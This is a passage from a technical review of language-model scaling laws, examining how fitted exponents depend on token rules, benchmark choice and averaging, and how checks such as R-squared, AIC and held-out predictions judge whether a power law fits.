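On GSM8K, the constants of the reference-likelihood law were already stable when fitted to checkpoints that had used about 100,000 times less compute than the target. The law's predictions were about as accurate as those of the other two laws, slightly better for small k and slightly worse for large k. The advantage in stability disappeared on MATH, where κ was stable over only two orders of magnitude, compared with three for the compute exponent α.

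This stability has a more limited use than it first appears to. The third law links two measurements of the same checkpoint, so anyone forecasting a model that does not exist yet must first forecast its reference likelihood with an ordinary scaling law. If that likelihood follows −log G = aN^(−b) and the floor ξ₀ is zero, substitution gives

$$-\log \text{pass@}k = K_0\,a^{\kappa} N^{-b\kappa}.$$

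The exponent for the pass rate is then b times κ. Because κ grows with the number of attempts k, the same loss curve gives a steeper pass-rate curve at larger k. Two architectures with the same b would have the same pass-rate exponent only if they also had the same κ, and a study of one family cannot test whether they do.

The paper also derives the first law from the second. For a fixed compute budget, the product ND is fixed, and the best split between parameters and tokens is the one where

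$$\beta N_0 N^{-\beta} = \gamma D_0 D^{-\gamma}.$$

At any other split, moving some compute from one side to the other would lower the sum. Following the best split as the budget grows makes both terms fall at the same rate, with exponent

$$\alpha = \left(\frac{1}{\beta} + \frac{1}{\gamma}\right)^{-1}.$$

For the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, 0.34 and 0.28, this gives 0.154. If a researcher instead keeps the number of tokens per parameter constant, the exponent in compute eventually falls to half the smaller of the two, or 0.14. A model whose parameter count is r times the best value for its budget has an excess loss that is higher by the factor

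$$\Phi(r) = \frac{\gamma\, r^{-\beta} + \beta\, r^{\gamma}}{\beta + \gamma}.$$

With the same two exponents, a model four times too large has an excess loss only 9 percent too high, but a well-proportioned model could match it with 57 percent of the compute. Comparing architectures by compute can therefore go wrong if one has a worse split between parameters and tokens.

### NCP-ArchPreview against OLMo-3-7B

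The Intern-NCP team ran its comparison with this problem in mind. NCP-ArchPreview is a transformer with an extra eight-layer module in the middle. After the first 16 layers, the model averages the internal representations of every four consecutive tokens into one vector, which the team calls a concept. The module predicts the next concept from the previous ones, as a weighted mixture of entries in a learned vocabulary, and another 16 layers use that prediction to predict the next token. The module adds about a quarter more parameters but only about 6 percent more computation, because it runs once for every four tokens.

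The resulting model, NCP-ArchPreview, has 8.9 billion parameters. After training on the same 5.73 trillion tokens as OLMo-3-7B, it had a loss 0.091 nats lower, and it had matched OLMo-3-7B's final loss after 51.3 percent of the tokens. Because it is also larger, the team trained two more plain transformers for the first 200 billion tokens, one with 34 layers to match its computation and one with 40 layers to match its parameters. NCP-ArchPreview clearly beat the 34-layer model and came close to the 40-layer one with 85 percent of its computation. The new architecture therefore has a substantial advantage when loss is plotted against compute, but none when it is plotted against parameter count.

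The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* plots its scaling law against compute. The team chose five budgets between 10^19 and 10^20 floating-point operations, trained five or six combinations of model size and token count at each, and tuned the learning rates. They then compared the curve of the best validation loss at each budget with the curve for OLMo-3. OLMo-3 needed 1.74 times as much compute as the new architecture to reach the same loss.

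The technical report gives no exponent, coefficient or R-squared for either curve, but it lists the losses for NCP-ArchPreview. The lowest losses at the five budgets are 2.759, 2.599, 2.537, 2.476 and 2.449. A log-log fit to them gives an exponent of 0.052 in compute, with an R-squared of 0.999. Because the slope is so shallow, a multiplier of 1.74 corresponds to a loss gap of only about 3 percent, and an error of half a percent in either curve changes the multiplier by about 10 percent.

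The main run provides a rough check at more than 2,000 times the compute of the largest budget in the fit. Reaching the same loss with 51.3 percent of the tokens, at 34 layers' worth of computation per token instead of 32, gives a multiplier of about 1.8. This is similar to the multiplier from the fit, as one would expect if the architectures had nearly the same exponent. The comparison is loose because the main run's figure is based on training loss and there was no search for the best split.

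### Exponents in other architecture papers

The fitted loss in that study is the loss on held-out pretraining text, while the benchmark losses come from separate tests of the finished model. Other architecture papers also fit something other than the loss on maths or code. *Complex KDA* (2026), which compares two versions of a recurrent form of attention, fits a separate law to each architecture and predicts the held-out largest run, with 1.7 billion parameters, with low error. The confidence intervals are still wide, and the interval for one of the transformer baseline's exponents runs from 0.325 to 0.458. Validation loss slightly favoured the older recurrent version, while benchmark results were mixed.

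*CART* (2026) reports an exponent of 0.458 from four sizes of a recurrent transformer, with an R-squared of about 0.999. It calls this steep for a transformer, giving 0.3 to 0.4 as the usual range. But the fit relates perplexity (e raised to the loss) to model width, so the fitted loss falls linearly with the logarithm of width. Another fit in the paper, perplexity = 683 × width^(−0.51), would bring the loss to zero at a width of about 360,000. *CART* includes no ordinary transformers of matching size, so it doesn't show whether the recurrent model's exponent is steeper than theirs.

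*Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) fits a power law with a floor to the loss on individual benchmarks as a function of compute. According to the paper, the fitted constants apply only to one pairing of model and benchmark. An architecture's exponent on GSM8K therefore does not reliably predict its exponent on MBPP.

### When the loss and the pass rate disagree

NCP-ArchPreview and OLMo-3-7B directly test reference likelihood across two architectures, because the team measured both the likelihood and the share of problems solved. Stage 1 is the main pretraining run, and Stage 2 is a shorter run of about 100 billion tokens on a different mixture of data.

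| Benchmark | Stage | OLMo-3-7B, bits per byte | NCP-ArchPreview, bits per byte | OLMo-3-7B, % solved | NCP-ArchPreview, % solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | 1 | 0.405 | 0.400 | 39.3 | 45.3 |
| HumanEval | 1 | 0.384 | 0.364 | 27.1 | 31.4 |
| MBPP | 1 | 0.475 | 0.473 | 34.5 | 35.9 |
| GSM8K | 2 | 0.356 | 0.381 | 79.7 | 83.0 |
| HumanEval | 2 | 0.362 | 0.339 | 49.3 | 45.6 |
| MBPP | 2 | 0.443 | 0.454 | 49.0 | 50.9 |

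The model with the lower loss solves more problems on all three benchmarks after Stage 1, but fewer on all three after Stage 2. Some of these gaps are small. On HumanEval, a difference of 3.7 points is about six of the 164 problems.

The losses are noisy too. Over 14 checkpoints of NCP-ArchPreview in Stage 1, the share of HumanEval problems solved rose from 20 to 31 percent, while the loss on the reference programs varied between 0.350 and 0.383, starting at 0.374 and ending at 0.364. The gap of 0.020 between the two architectures is smaller than that range. Heineman and colleagues found reference likelihood much less noisy, but they compared models trained on different data, which may differ more on code than these two architectures do.

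The two measures disagree partly because a reference answer is only one of many possible solutions. At 0.400 bits per byte, a 300-byte reference solution has a total loss of 120 bits, so the model has about a 1 in 10^36 chance of writing it word for word. Yet the same model solves 45 percent of GSM8K problems, so nearly all its correct answers differ from the reference. Schaeffer and colleagues call it an open question why the likelihood of one solution should predict the pass rate, and whether the link would hold if developers optimised for it.

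Style is probably part of the explanation. Between the two stages, the share of GSM8K problems that NCP-ArchPreview solves rose from 45 to 83 percent, while its loss on the reference solutions fell by only 5 percent. A model that learns a new way of laying out its working can become much better at arithmetic without assigning much more probability to the benchmark's wording. OLMo-3-7B gained about as many points on GSM8K, but its loss fell by 12 percent. If the two models learned different styles from the same Stage 2 data, the one that stayed closer to the reference style would have the lower loss whether or not it reasoned better.

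By contrast, the Pythia results show a stable relation over a very wide range of compute, and the Stage 1 rows of the table all point the same way. In both cases, the models compared were trained on the same general text and had no later training to change how they write solutions. Researchers can therefore trust the loss more when they compare architectures straight after pretraining on identical data.

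Even then, an average over tokens can miss rare but fatal errors. Xie and colleagues imagine a model that follows a good distribution p most of the time and a corrupted one r with probability ε:

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)\,p + \varepsilon\, r.$$

Since q is never less than (1 − ε)p, the loss per token rises by at most −ln(1 − ε), which is 0.05 nats for ε = 0.05. But when the model generates text, about one token in 20 comes from the corrupted distribution, and the chance that a 100-token solution contains none is 0.95^100, or 0.6 percent. For this reason they used the likelihood of correct answers to judge data mixtures during pretraining, and switched to generated answers for the final phase of training. The argument describes a worst case. On a benchmark where the loss is 0.5 nats, a rise of 0.05 is 10 percent, which would be detectable in a careful comparison but would still look like a modest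 setback rather than a collapse.

Contamination means that benchmark problems appear in the training text. A model that has seen the reference answers gives them a high probability whatever its ability. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues found that INCITE, one of their five model families, was a slight outlier and suspected contamination. Two architectures trained on the same text are equally exposed to it, but larger models tend to memorise more, so contamination could make the fitted line steeper for whichever architecture memorises better. Xie and colleagues removed training text that shared runs of ten tokens with the standard benchmarks, which removes copies but not paraphrases.

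Another way to reduce the influence of one solution's style is to measure the loss on many solutions from a strong model. The Intern-NCP team did this to choose between three data mixtures for Stage 2, because the mixtures with lower final training loss had produced models that did worse on benchmarks. They collected 177,202 solutions from Qwen3.7-Plus and computed the loss per token on them, averaging first within each of 63 sources and then within each ability. On competition maths, the three mixtures had losses of 0.574, 0.595 and 0.608 nats, and the models solved 43.7, 41.7 and 37.2 percent of the problems in MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH. The rankings by loss and by benchmark score also agreed for code, academic science and logical reasoning.

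The *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* gives R-squared values for straight lines relating these losses to benchmark scores: 0.999 for HumanEval, 0.906 for MBPP, 0.885 for MATH-500 and 0.531 for a set of logical reasoning tasks. Each line is fitted to three points, which leaves one degree of freedom, so R-squared has to exceed 0.994 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and only the HumanEval value does.

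*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extends the same approach to 80 measures computed from the probabilities a model gives to expert solutions. Scoring only the last 1,000 tokens of each solution worked better than scoring all of it, so which part of a reference answer is scored can also affect a ranking. The three Stage 2 mixtures were all used to train the same architecture, so the results do not show whether the loss on a strong model's solutions would rank two different architectures correctly.

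## Fits on twelve benchmarks with tokens growing in step with parameters

The slope of a line fitted to loss against parameter count depends on how many tokens each size of model trains on. Krajewski and colleagues used 20 tokens per parameter for their main fits, so a model twice as large trained on twice as many tokens.

### A power law for log accuracy

The team ran 130 experiments with one transformer design, at sizes from about 40 million to 17.6 billion parameters and with up to 357 billion tokens. Three quarters of the training text came from the web, 15 percent was code and 10 percent was maths reasoning. They fitted accuracy directly, without going through the loss:

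$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}},$$

where Q is the accuracy and C the training compute. For multiple-choice tests they first rescaled the accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1.

Under this law, accuracy plotted against log compute is an S-shaped curve, as it is in their data. The curve is steepest where Q = 1/e, or 37 percent, and a larger exponent makes it steeper there. At that point, accuracy rises at a rate of 32 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute when α = 0.37, and 11 points when α = 0.13.

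Training compute C is about 6ND for a model with N parameters trained on D tokens. Here D = 20N, so C ≈ 120N², and an exponent of α in compute is 2α in parameters. The table gives both exponents, along with the law's average error on larger held-out models. The paper's list of coefficients seems to have its two columns mislabelled, since reading them as labelled gives ARC Easy an exponent of 8.5. The table's exponents come from reading the column headed A as e^(−α), which agrees with the paper's other fits.

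| Benchmark | Task | Exponent in compute | Exponent in parameters | Held-out error (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K | grade-school maths | 0.37 | 0.75 | 5.6 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a passage continues | 0.29 | 0.57 | 3.0 |
| SciQ | science questions | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.5 |
| Winogrande | working out what a pronoun refers to | 0.23 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| TriviaQA | trivia questions | 0.21 | 0.41 | 2.6 |
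| ARC Challenge | harder school science | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.7 |
| ARC Easy | easier school science | 0.18 | 0.37 | 1.9 |
| LAMBADA | predicting the last word of a passage | 0.18 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| HumanEval | short Python functions | 0.18 | 0.35 | 1.7 |
| PIQA | everyday physical reasoning | 0.15 | 0.31 | 1.5 |
| LBPP | harder Python problems | 0.14 | 0.28 | 1.5 |
| WebQS | short factual questions | 0.13 | 0.26 | 1.7 |

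The gains vary widely across benchmarks. Doubling both parameters and tokens would raise the share of problems a model solves from 50 to 66 percent on GSM8K, but only from 50 to 56 percent on WebQS.

These exponents come from models trained on one mixture of text. Models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, stayed at chance on maths and code, so no power law could be fitted to those benchmarks. The power law still fitted the eight benchmarks on which the C4 models scored more than ten points above chance.

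The parameter count includes the embeddings. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, they make up about 70 percent of the smallest model in the fit and 9 percent of the largest, so excluding them would noticeably lower the exponents.

### How well the fits extrapolate

To test extrapolation, the team fitted runs of up to 6 × 10^21 floating-point operations and predicted runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over the twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, or 4.7 percent of the score. GSM8K had the largest error in points. LBPP had the largest relative error, 13.4 percent, because its scores are low. A more flexible formula, a smooth join of two power laws with six constants, had a slightly larger average error of 2.5 points. Each formula was more accurate on six benchmarks.

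These are good forecasts, but at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, 6.7 times the compute is only 2.6 times the parameters. In the worked example of P and Q, testing on a held-out model twice the size of the largest fitted one did not reveal the bend in P's curve, but testing on one four times the size did.

The law also assumes that accuracy can reach 100 percent. When the team added a constant to allow a lower ceiling, seven of the fitted ceilings stayed at 100 percent. The ceiling was 90 percent for PIQA and 91 percent for HellaSwag, and the errors on those two fell to 0.2 and 0.8 points. But the ceiling was 51 percent for WebQS and 78 percent for Winogrande, which the team considers unlikely to be correct. Both of these estimates came from models that scored far below 100 percent.

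### Direct fits against the two-stage method

Earlier work usually predicted accuracy in two stages, first fitting a curve to loss as a function of compute, then fitting a second curve that converts loss to accuracy. Architecture comparisons rely on the first kind of fit.

Krajewski and colleagues applied both methods to the same runs, taking the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer as the loss. The average held-out error was 1.5 points for the direct power law, 4.4 points for the two-stage method with a straight line as its second stage, and 4.7 points with a logistic curve. They attribute the two-stage method's larger error to its second stage, which magnifies any error in the forecast loss. The second stage itself fitted well, with the loss accounting for more than 95 percent of the variation in accuracy on the benchmarks they checked.

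According to the paper, these averages cover all the benchmarks, but they match the mean of only five, all multiple-choice: ARC Easy, ARC Challenge, SciQ, PIQA and HellaSwag. The comparison therefore gives little reason to prefer the direct method on maths and code. It does show that a good forecast of benchmark loss can produce a poor forecast of accuracy.

### What the token rule does to the slope

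The Chinchilla form shows why the token rule matters. If every size trains on the same number of tokens D, the data term is a constant and joins the floor:

$$L(N) = \left(E + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right) + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}.$$

Only the last term falls as the model grows. The apparent exponent is α times the share of the loss above the raised floor, so it is lower than it would be with unlimited data. If instead D = kN, with k the fixed ratio, both terms fall:

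$$L(N) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B\,k^{-\beta}}{N^{\beta}}.$$

The constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula determine the size of the effect. The table below shows log-log lines fitted to the formula's losses at 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 billion parameters, under four rules for the number of training tokens.

| Tokens for each model | Fitted exponent | R-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
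| 20 billion at every size | 0.048 | 0.986 |
| 100 billion at every size | 0.051 | 0.987 |
| 20 per parameter | 0.105 | 0.993 |
| 100 per parameter | 0.091 | 0.992 |

All four rows describe the same architecture, but the exponent more than doubles when tokens grow with parameters. R-squared does not reflect this difference.

Suppose a team trains a new design on 20 tokens per parameter and compares it with a baseline trained on 20 billion tokens at every size. Even if the two designs are identical, the new one will have an exponent of 0.105 and the baseline 0.048. The curves cross at 1 billion parameters, where both models trained on 20 billion tokens. At 4 billion parameters, the new design has a loss of 2.27 and the baseline 2.45, because the new design trained on 80 billion tokens and the baseline on only 20 billion.

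Even when two architectures are trained under the same type of token rule, a difference in token budget can change their fitted exponents. If every model size gets the same number of tokens, the data term is constant across sizes and the fit counts it as part of the floor. Longer training shrinks that term, which makes the exponent slightly larger. With a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, longer training makes the exponent smaller, because the data term then falls with size, and shrinking it makes the floor a larger share of the loss. A comparison therefore needs both architectures to have the same token count at each size, and the resulting exponents still apply only to that rule.

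The runs with other ratios allow a check on real benchmarks. Krajewski and colleagues trained models at five ratios, from 10 to 160, and fitted a law with separate terms for parameters and tokens:

$$-\log Q = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

For GSM8K, α is 0.82 and β is 0.65, and the exponent of 0.75 at the fixed ratio lies between them. The same is true for ten of the other benchmarks, and for ARC Easy the exponent falls outside the range by less than 0.01. In the GSM8K fit, the local exponent at 7 billion parameters is 0.73 if tokens keep growing at 20 per parameter, and 0.36 if every model size trains on 140 billion tokens.

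### Can one ratio separate the two exponents?

A fixed ratio of tokens to parameters gives a well-defined slope, but it makes α and β very hard to tell apart. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the similarity of the parameter and data terms. At a fixed ratio, the parameter term is proportional to N^(−α) and the data term to N^(−β). With the exponents of Hoffmann and colleagues, the ratio between the terms changes by only 18 percent over a 15-fold range of model sizes, so the fit estimates their sum well but the size of each term poorly.

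Starting from the same constants, halving A and raising B by a third changes the predicted losses by less than 1 percent for models with 0.25 to 4 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens per parameter. But for a model with 1 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens, it lowers the predicted loss from 2.33 to 2.24, or nearly 4 percent. A fit to runs at one ratio of tokens to parameters could therefore produce either set of constants.

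If α and β are equal, the terms merge:

$$L(N) = E + \frac{A + B\,k^{-\alpha}}{N^{\alpha}}.$$

Kricheli and colleagues recommend reporting this reduced form when all the runs share a ratio, because the data then cannot separate the full law's two coefficients and the reduced form has only one. For several ratios, they give a test that needs no training and compares the variance of k^(−β) over the planned ratios with a threshold. A design with equal numbers of runs at 20 and 400 tokens per parameter passes, and one with a single ratio never does. Of the 24 published designs they checked, 11 passed, including that of Hoffmann and colleagues.

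They also compared two designs in practice, using transformers with 5 to 77 million parameters. In the collinear design, each model trained at one of 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. In the non-collinear design, ten model sizes each trained on 12 amounts of data, from about 10 to 276 million tokens, so the ratio varied much more widely. They fitted four scaling laws, including the Chinchilla form, on five text collections, and tested both designs on the same held-out runs.

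| Design | R-squared on fitted runs | R-squared on held-out runs | Held-out error (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Collinear | 0.985 | 0.837 | 0.237 |
| Non-collinear | 0.953 | 0.932 | 0.156 |

The collinear design, in which tokens grow in step with parameters, gave the better fit but predicted held-out runs less accurately. Its runs lie in a narrow band, so a formula can follow them closely even when its constants are wrong. The non-collinear design predicted better in 97 percent of 1,500 comparisons, but these are far from independent because they reuse the same trained models with different starting points for the fitting program. Much of its advantage came from held-out runs outside the band. Near the band, the two designs predicted about equally well for Wikipedia and for RedPajama, a collection of web and other text. This supports Krajewski and colleagues' extrapolation from runs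 at 20 tokens per parameter to larger models at the same ratio.

The non-collinear design predicted better, but it may not have recovered the true exponents, which nobody knows for real text. Its fit to the Wikipedia runs gives reason for doubt because it put the floor at zero, the lowest value the fitting program allowed. A floor of zero would mean the text is entirely predictable, which is implausible. The collinear fit put the floor at 1.86 nats.

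The fits also disagree about which exponent is larger. Under the Chinchilla form, the best model size for a compute budget C grows as

$$N^{*} \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}.$$

This power is 0.36 in the collinear fit, so α is about 1.8 times β. It is 0.68 in the non-collinear fit, so β is about 2.1 times α. A researcher using the collinear fit would put most of any extra compute into more tokens, and one using the non-collinear fit would put most of it into more parameters.

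The advantage may also be limited to small models. Kricheli and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten public sets of training runs, some with models above 1 billion parameters. With equal numbers of runs, the non-collinear selections gave better forecasts 50 percent of the time, even where the test predicted that the collinear ones would do badly. A wide spread of ratios still makes sense for estimating α and β separately, but the evidence that it improves forecasts comes mainly from models with fewer than 80 million parameters.

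### Exponents differ from one benchmark to the next

The Apple exponents describe accuracy, so their spread could in principle come from the scoring. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* instead fits a continuous measure, the perplexity of the reference answer, with a separate Chinchilla fit for each benchmark. The fits cover transformers at six sizes between 30 million and 3 billion parameters, trained on up to 100 billion tokens. The exponents describe this perplexity, which is computed from the answer's loss per character, so they need not equal the exponents of the loss itself. The last column gives the average error in predicting a model size left out of the fit.

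| Benchmark | α (parameters) | β (tokens) | Floor (perplexity) | Error on a left-out size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.16 | 0.09 | 2.16 | 11% |
| SimpleQA | 0.23 | 0.96 | 1.72 | 21% |
| ARC Challenge | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 6% |
| ARC Easy | 0.36 | 0.22 | 1.03 | 14% |
| Natural Questions | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.26 | 17% |
| OpenBookQA | 0.37 | 0.21 | 1.66 | 9% |
| HellaSwag | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.37 | 5% |
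| SciQ | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 24% |
| StrategyQA | 2.00 | 0.46 | 7.67 | 15% |

Excluding StrategyQA, α varies more than threefold, about as much as the exponents in the Apple study. StrategyQA's α is exactly 2.0000, which looks like the upper limit of the search. In a refit with runs in which the models could look up documents, StrategyQA's α fell to 1.18 and SimpleQA's β fell from 0.96 to 0.53. SciQ's floor is a perplexity below 1, which is impossible because it would require probabilities above 1.

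Several of these constants are therefore unreliable, and a difference between 0.36 and 0.39 is not meaningful. The difference between CommonsenseQA and SciQ is harder to dismiss, though SciQ also has the largest error on held-out sizes, so anyone claiming that one design scales better than another has to name the benchmark.

### Why an average over benchmarks bends

Researchers often average the losses on several benchmarks and fit one line to the result. Suppose each benchmark loss follows an exact power law, a_i N^(−b_i), with no floor. The local exponent of the average is then

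$$\sum_i w_i\,b_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{a_i N^{-b_i}}{\sum_j a_j N^{-b_j}},$$

where w_i is the share of the total loss that comes from benchmark i. The losses with steep exponents shrink fastest, so their shares shrink too, and the exponent of the average drifts down towards the smallest b_i. The curvature on log axes equals the variance of the exponents, weighted by these shares. The average follows a power law only if all the exponents are equal.

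The exponents in the Apple table range from 0.26 to 0.75. If two benchmarks with those extreme exponents both have a loss of 1 nat at 1 billion parameters, their average loss has a local exponent of 0.65 at 62.5 million parameters, 0.51 at 1 billion and 0.36 at 16 billion.

Averaging can also create a false difference between architectures. Suppose a second architecture has the same two exponents and the same loss on the first benchmark, but half the loss on the steep one. At 1 billion parameters, its average loss has an exponent of 0.42, compared with 0.51 for the first architecture. The second architecture appears to scale worse despite its lower loss, as Q did next to P, although there is no floor here.

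Averaging the logarithms of the losses avoids this. The mean of several straight lines is a straight line whose slope is the mean of their slopes, so both architectures would have an exponent of 0.505. Averaging the logarithms doesn't correct for floors, which still bend each line.

In practice, the bend can be too small to notice. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their law to the mean rescaled score on ten benchmarks, leaving out GSM8K and LBPP, and the held-out error was 1.2 points. They note that the theoretically right formula for a mean is unclear. They also dropped every model that scored within five points of chance on any of the ten benchmarks, which removes the smallest models and shortens the range over which a bend could show.

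## A fit with R-squared of 0.965 that failed its own checks

No power law matches real losses exactly, so a researcher has to decide how large a misfit to accept. Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, set their limits before they looked at the results, and none of their main fits met those limits.

Feng and Frank trained small GPT-2-type transformers on amounts of text closer to what a young child hears than to what a commercial model is trained on. The text came from BabyView, which contains transcripts of children's everyday home life, and TinyDialogues, which contains synthetic conversations written for a two-year-old. The models had 13.9 million or 91.6 million parameters. The training sets doubled in size seven times, from 25,000 to 3.2 million words, with three random draws of text at each size. Feng and Frank then fitted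 a power law with a floor to the loss on held-out text as a function of the number of training words, giving more weight to sizes where the three draws agreed closely. The fit is against data rather than parameters, but the checks use only pairs of size and loss, so they work the same way for a fit against parameter count.

| Check | What a fit needed to pass |
| --- | --- |
| Precision of the constants | exponent between 0.05 and 1.5, known to within half its own value, and the same from every starting point of the fitting program |
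| Rival curves | an information criterion at least 2 points better than a log-linear curve's and at most 2 points worse than a log-quadratic curve's |
| Fit and residuals | weighted R-squared of at least 0.98, no residual above 2.5 standard deviations, no more than four neighbouring residuals with the same sign |
| Leave-one-size-out prediction | at least 7 of 8 left-out sizes within two standard deviations, with an average error at most 1.1 times the log-quadratic curve's |
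| Agreement across draws | three separate fits, one per draw, with exponents consistent with the pooled fit |

No main fit passed all five checks, for either source or either model size. The power-law fit for the small model trained on BabyView had a weighted R-squared of 0.965, but its information criterion was 71.9, compared with 58.5 for the log-linear curve (lower is better). In representative leave-one-size-out tests, the refitted curves correctly predicted zero to two of the eight sizes.

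Feng and Frank limit the conclusion to their own models and fitting procedure. Part of the misfit may come from the training, because every model used the same settings, including 20 passes over its data. When they tried seven other settings on 20 combinations of source, model and data size, the original settings were never the best, and in 14 cases the strongest regularisation with 40 passes worked best. Settings that suit one end of the range better than the other will bend a scaling curve, and this can happen with a new architecture as easily as with a small corpus.

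### Why R-squared is high for almost any falling curve

R-squared compares the fitted line with a flat line at the average log loss, which is easy to beat when the loss falls steadily. If a researcher trains five sizes, each double the last, and the loss never rises from one size to the next, R-squared is at least 0.5 whatever the shape of the curve. It equals 0.5 when the four smaller sizes have identical losses and only the largest does better, even though that pattern is not a power law.

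Smoother curves give a much higher R-squared, even when they aren't power laws. A loss that falls from 0.70 to 0.50 in equal steps of 0.05 per doubling of parameters is logarithmic, but a power law fits it with an exponent of 0.12 and an R-squared of 0.998. If the loss instead falls in proportion to the number of parameters added, more than half of the drop comes at the last doubling, and R-squared is still 0.84.

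Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, measured how many steps of reinforcement learning a model needed to solve logic puzzles with proofs of increasing depth. They fitted a power law and an exponential in five settings. The exponential was wrong in all five and overshot badly at large depths, but its R-squared was still between 0.90 and 0.97, compared with 0.993 to 0.998 for the power law. A clearly wrong curve can therefore reach an R-squared of 0.965.

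### Runs of residuals with the same sign

A long run of residuals with the same sign means the curve stays above or below the data over a range of sizes. Three likely causes, according to *From Approximation to Emergence*, are a change of regime, an effect of the data mixture, and a fault in the optimisation.

Feng and Frank's limit of four consecutive residuals of the same sign is lenient. A straight line fitted to eight points on a smoothly bending curve leaves two positive residuals, then four negative, then two positive, so the longest run is four and the fit passes. A limit on runs should therefore be used with other checks.

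With five sizes, the pattern is even weaker evidence. Noise around a truly straight line produces the U-shaped residuals that the floor left in P and Q (plus, minus, minus, minus, plus) about 7 percent of the time. Two independently trained architectures would both show this pattern by chance only about once in 200 times, so a reader should look at the residuals of all the architectures in a comparison together.

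Neighbouring residuals can also have the same sign for reasons unrelated to the curve. In each of Feng and Frank's draws, the larger training sets contained the smaller ones, so an unusual sample of text could shift the losses at several neighbouring sizes in the same direction. The same problem arises when a researcher counts several checkpoints from one training run as separate points.

### Comparing the power law with a rival curve

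A fairer competitor than a flat line is another falling curve. The usual score for such a contest is the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which *Logarithmic dispersion at marginal stability in collective attention* (2026) gives for least-squares fits as

$$\mathrm{AIC} = n \ln\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{SSE}}{n}\right) + 2k,$$

where n is the number of points, SSE is the sum of squared residuals and k is the number of fitted constants. A better fit lowers the first term, and every extra constant adds 2. Without that penalty, the curve with more constants would nearly always win, because it can bend towards the noise.

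When two curves have the same number of constants and the researcher fits both to the same log values, the penalty cancels and the difference depends only on their R-squared values:

$$\mathrm{AIC}_1 - \mathrm{AIC}_2 = n \ln\!\left(\frac{1 - R_1^2}{1 - R_2^2}\right).$$

The comparison depends on the ratio of the unexplained shares of variation. In one of Wang and colleagues' settings, the exponential left 3.3 percent of the variation unexplained and the power law left 0.7 percent. Both R-squared values are high, but the power law fit better by 13.9 points, which means the data are about a thousand times more probable under it.

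Feng and Frank used a small-sample version of the criterion, which adds a further 2k(k+1)/(n − k − 1). With eight sizes, a third constant adds 5.6 points to the penalty instead of 2. The power law with a floor has one more constant than the log-linear curve, but it scored 13.4 points worse, so it must also have fitted the data worse. This is odd, because with a suitable floor and exponent it can match a log-linear curve almost exactly. The fitting program probably stopped at a limit on one of the constants. The result also doesn't show that the log-linear curve fits well, since the criterion only ranks the candidates.

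The small-sample correction also shows why five or six sizes can settle so little. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a floor belongs in the law. Adding it pays off only if it divides the sum of squared residuals by at least the following factor:

| Number of sizes | Factor needed to justify a third constant |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 55 |
| 6 | 5.3 |
| 8 | 2.0 |

Architecture P's losses have a floor. If repeated runs vary by half a percent, adding the floor to the fit would typically reduce the squared residuals about tenfold. With five sizes, the criterion would wrongly reject the floor and keep the straight line. With eight sizes over the same range, it would usually accept the floor.

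For benchmark losses, the most important alternative to a power law is a logarithm, because a power of N with a small exponent is nearly a straight line in log N. *Logarithmic dispersion at marginal stability in collective attention* cautions in its own comparison that a small enough power can approximate a logarithm over a limited interval. In the example of equal steps, the best power law stays within 0.8 percent of the data. But ten doublings beyond the largest model, the logarithm gives a loss of zero and the power law gives 0.22.

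### Predicting a size that the fit did not use

In a leave-one-size-out test, the researcher removes one size, refits the curve to the others and predicts the missing loss. Feng and Frank counted a prediction as a success if it fell within two standard deviations of the measured loss. They required seven successes out of eight, but none of their curves had more than two. The margin was strict because they estimated the standard deviations from only three draws, so even a correct curve would succeed only about 80 percent of the time. That would still give six or seven successes out of eight.

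Most of these tests interpolate, since six of the eight sizes have neighbours on both sides. An architecture comparison depends on extrapolation, so the better test is to hold out a model larger than any in the fit. *Pixel is All You Need* did this with only four sizes in the fit, from 7.6 million to 130 million parameters. It trained five seeds (independent runs with different random numbers) at every size and fitted the median error per step, so one bad run could not move a point very far.

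The published line for the text tasks is 49.6 × N^(−0.360). It predicts errors of 0.165 at the smallest size and 0.060 at 130 million parameters, but the measured medians are 0.174 and 0.064. Since both ends lie above the line, the middle sizes must on balance lie below it, which is the pattern a floor on the error would leave. The published residual size implies an R-squared of 0.98 to 0.99. By R-squared and residual pattern, the fit looks little better than Feng and Frank's. But the held-out model with 458 million parameters had an error of 0.0374, below the predicted 0.0381, and a floor would have put it above the prediction. The line was fitted to only four points, too few for the pattern in their residuals to mean much.

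On the curve-tracing task, the large model landed 8 percent above its prediction, and including it in the fit lowers the exponent from 0.340 to 0.324. That could be the start of a floor or noise. To measure the noise, the paper resampled the five seeds at every size 4,000 times and refitted the line each time. The 90 percent interval for the miss is −4 to +24 percent on curve tracing and −26 to +23 percent on the text tasks. So the 2 percent miss was partly luck, and the test could not have ruled out a true miss of 20 percent.

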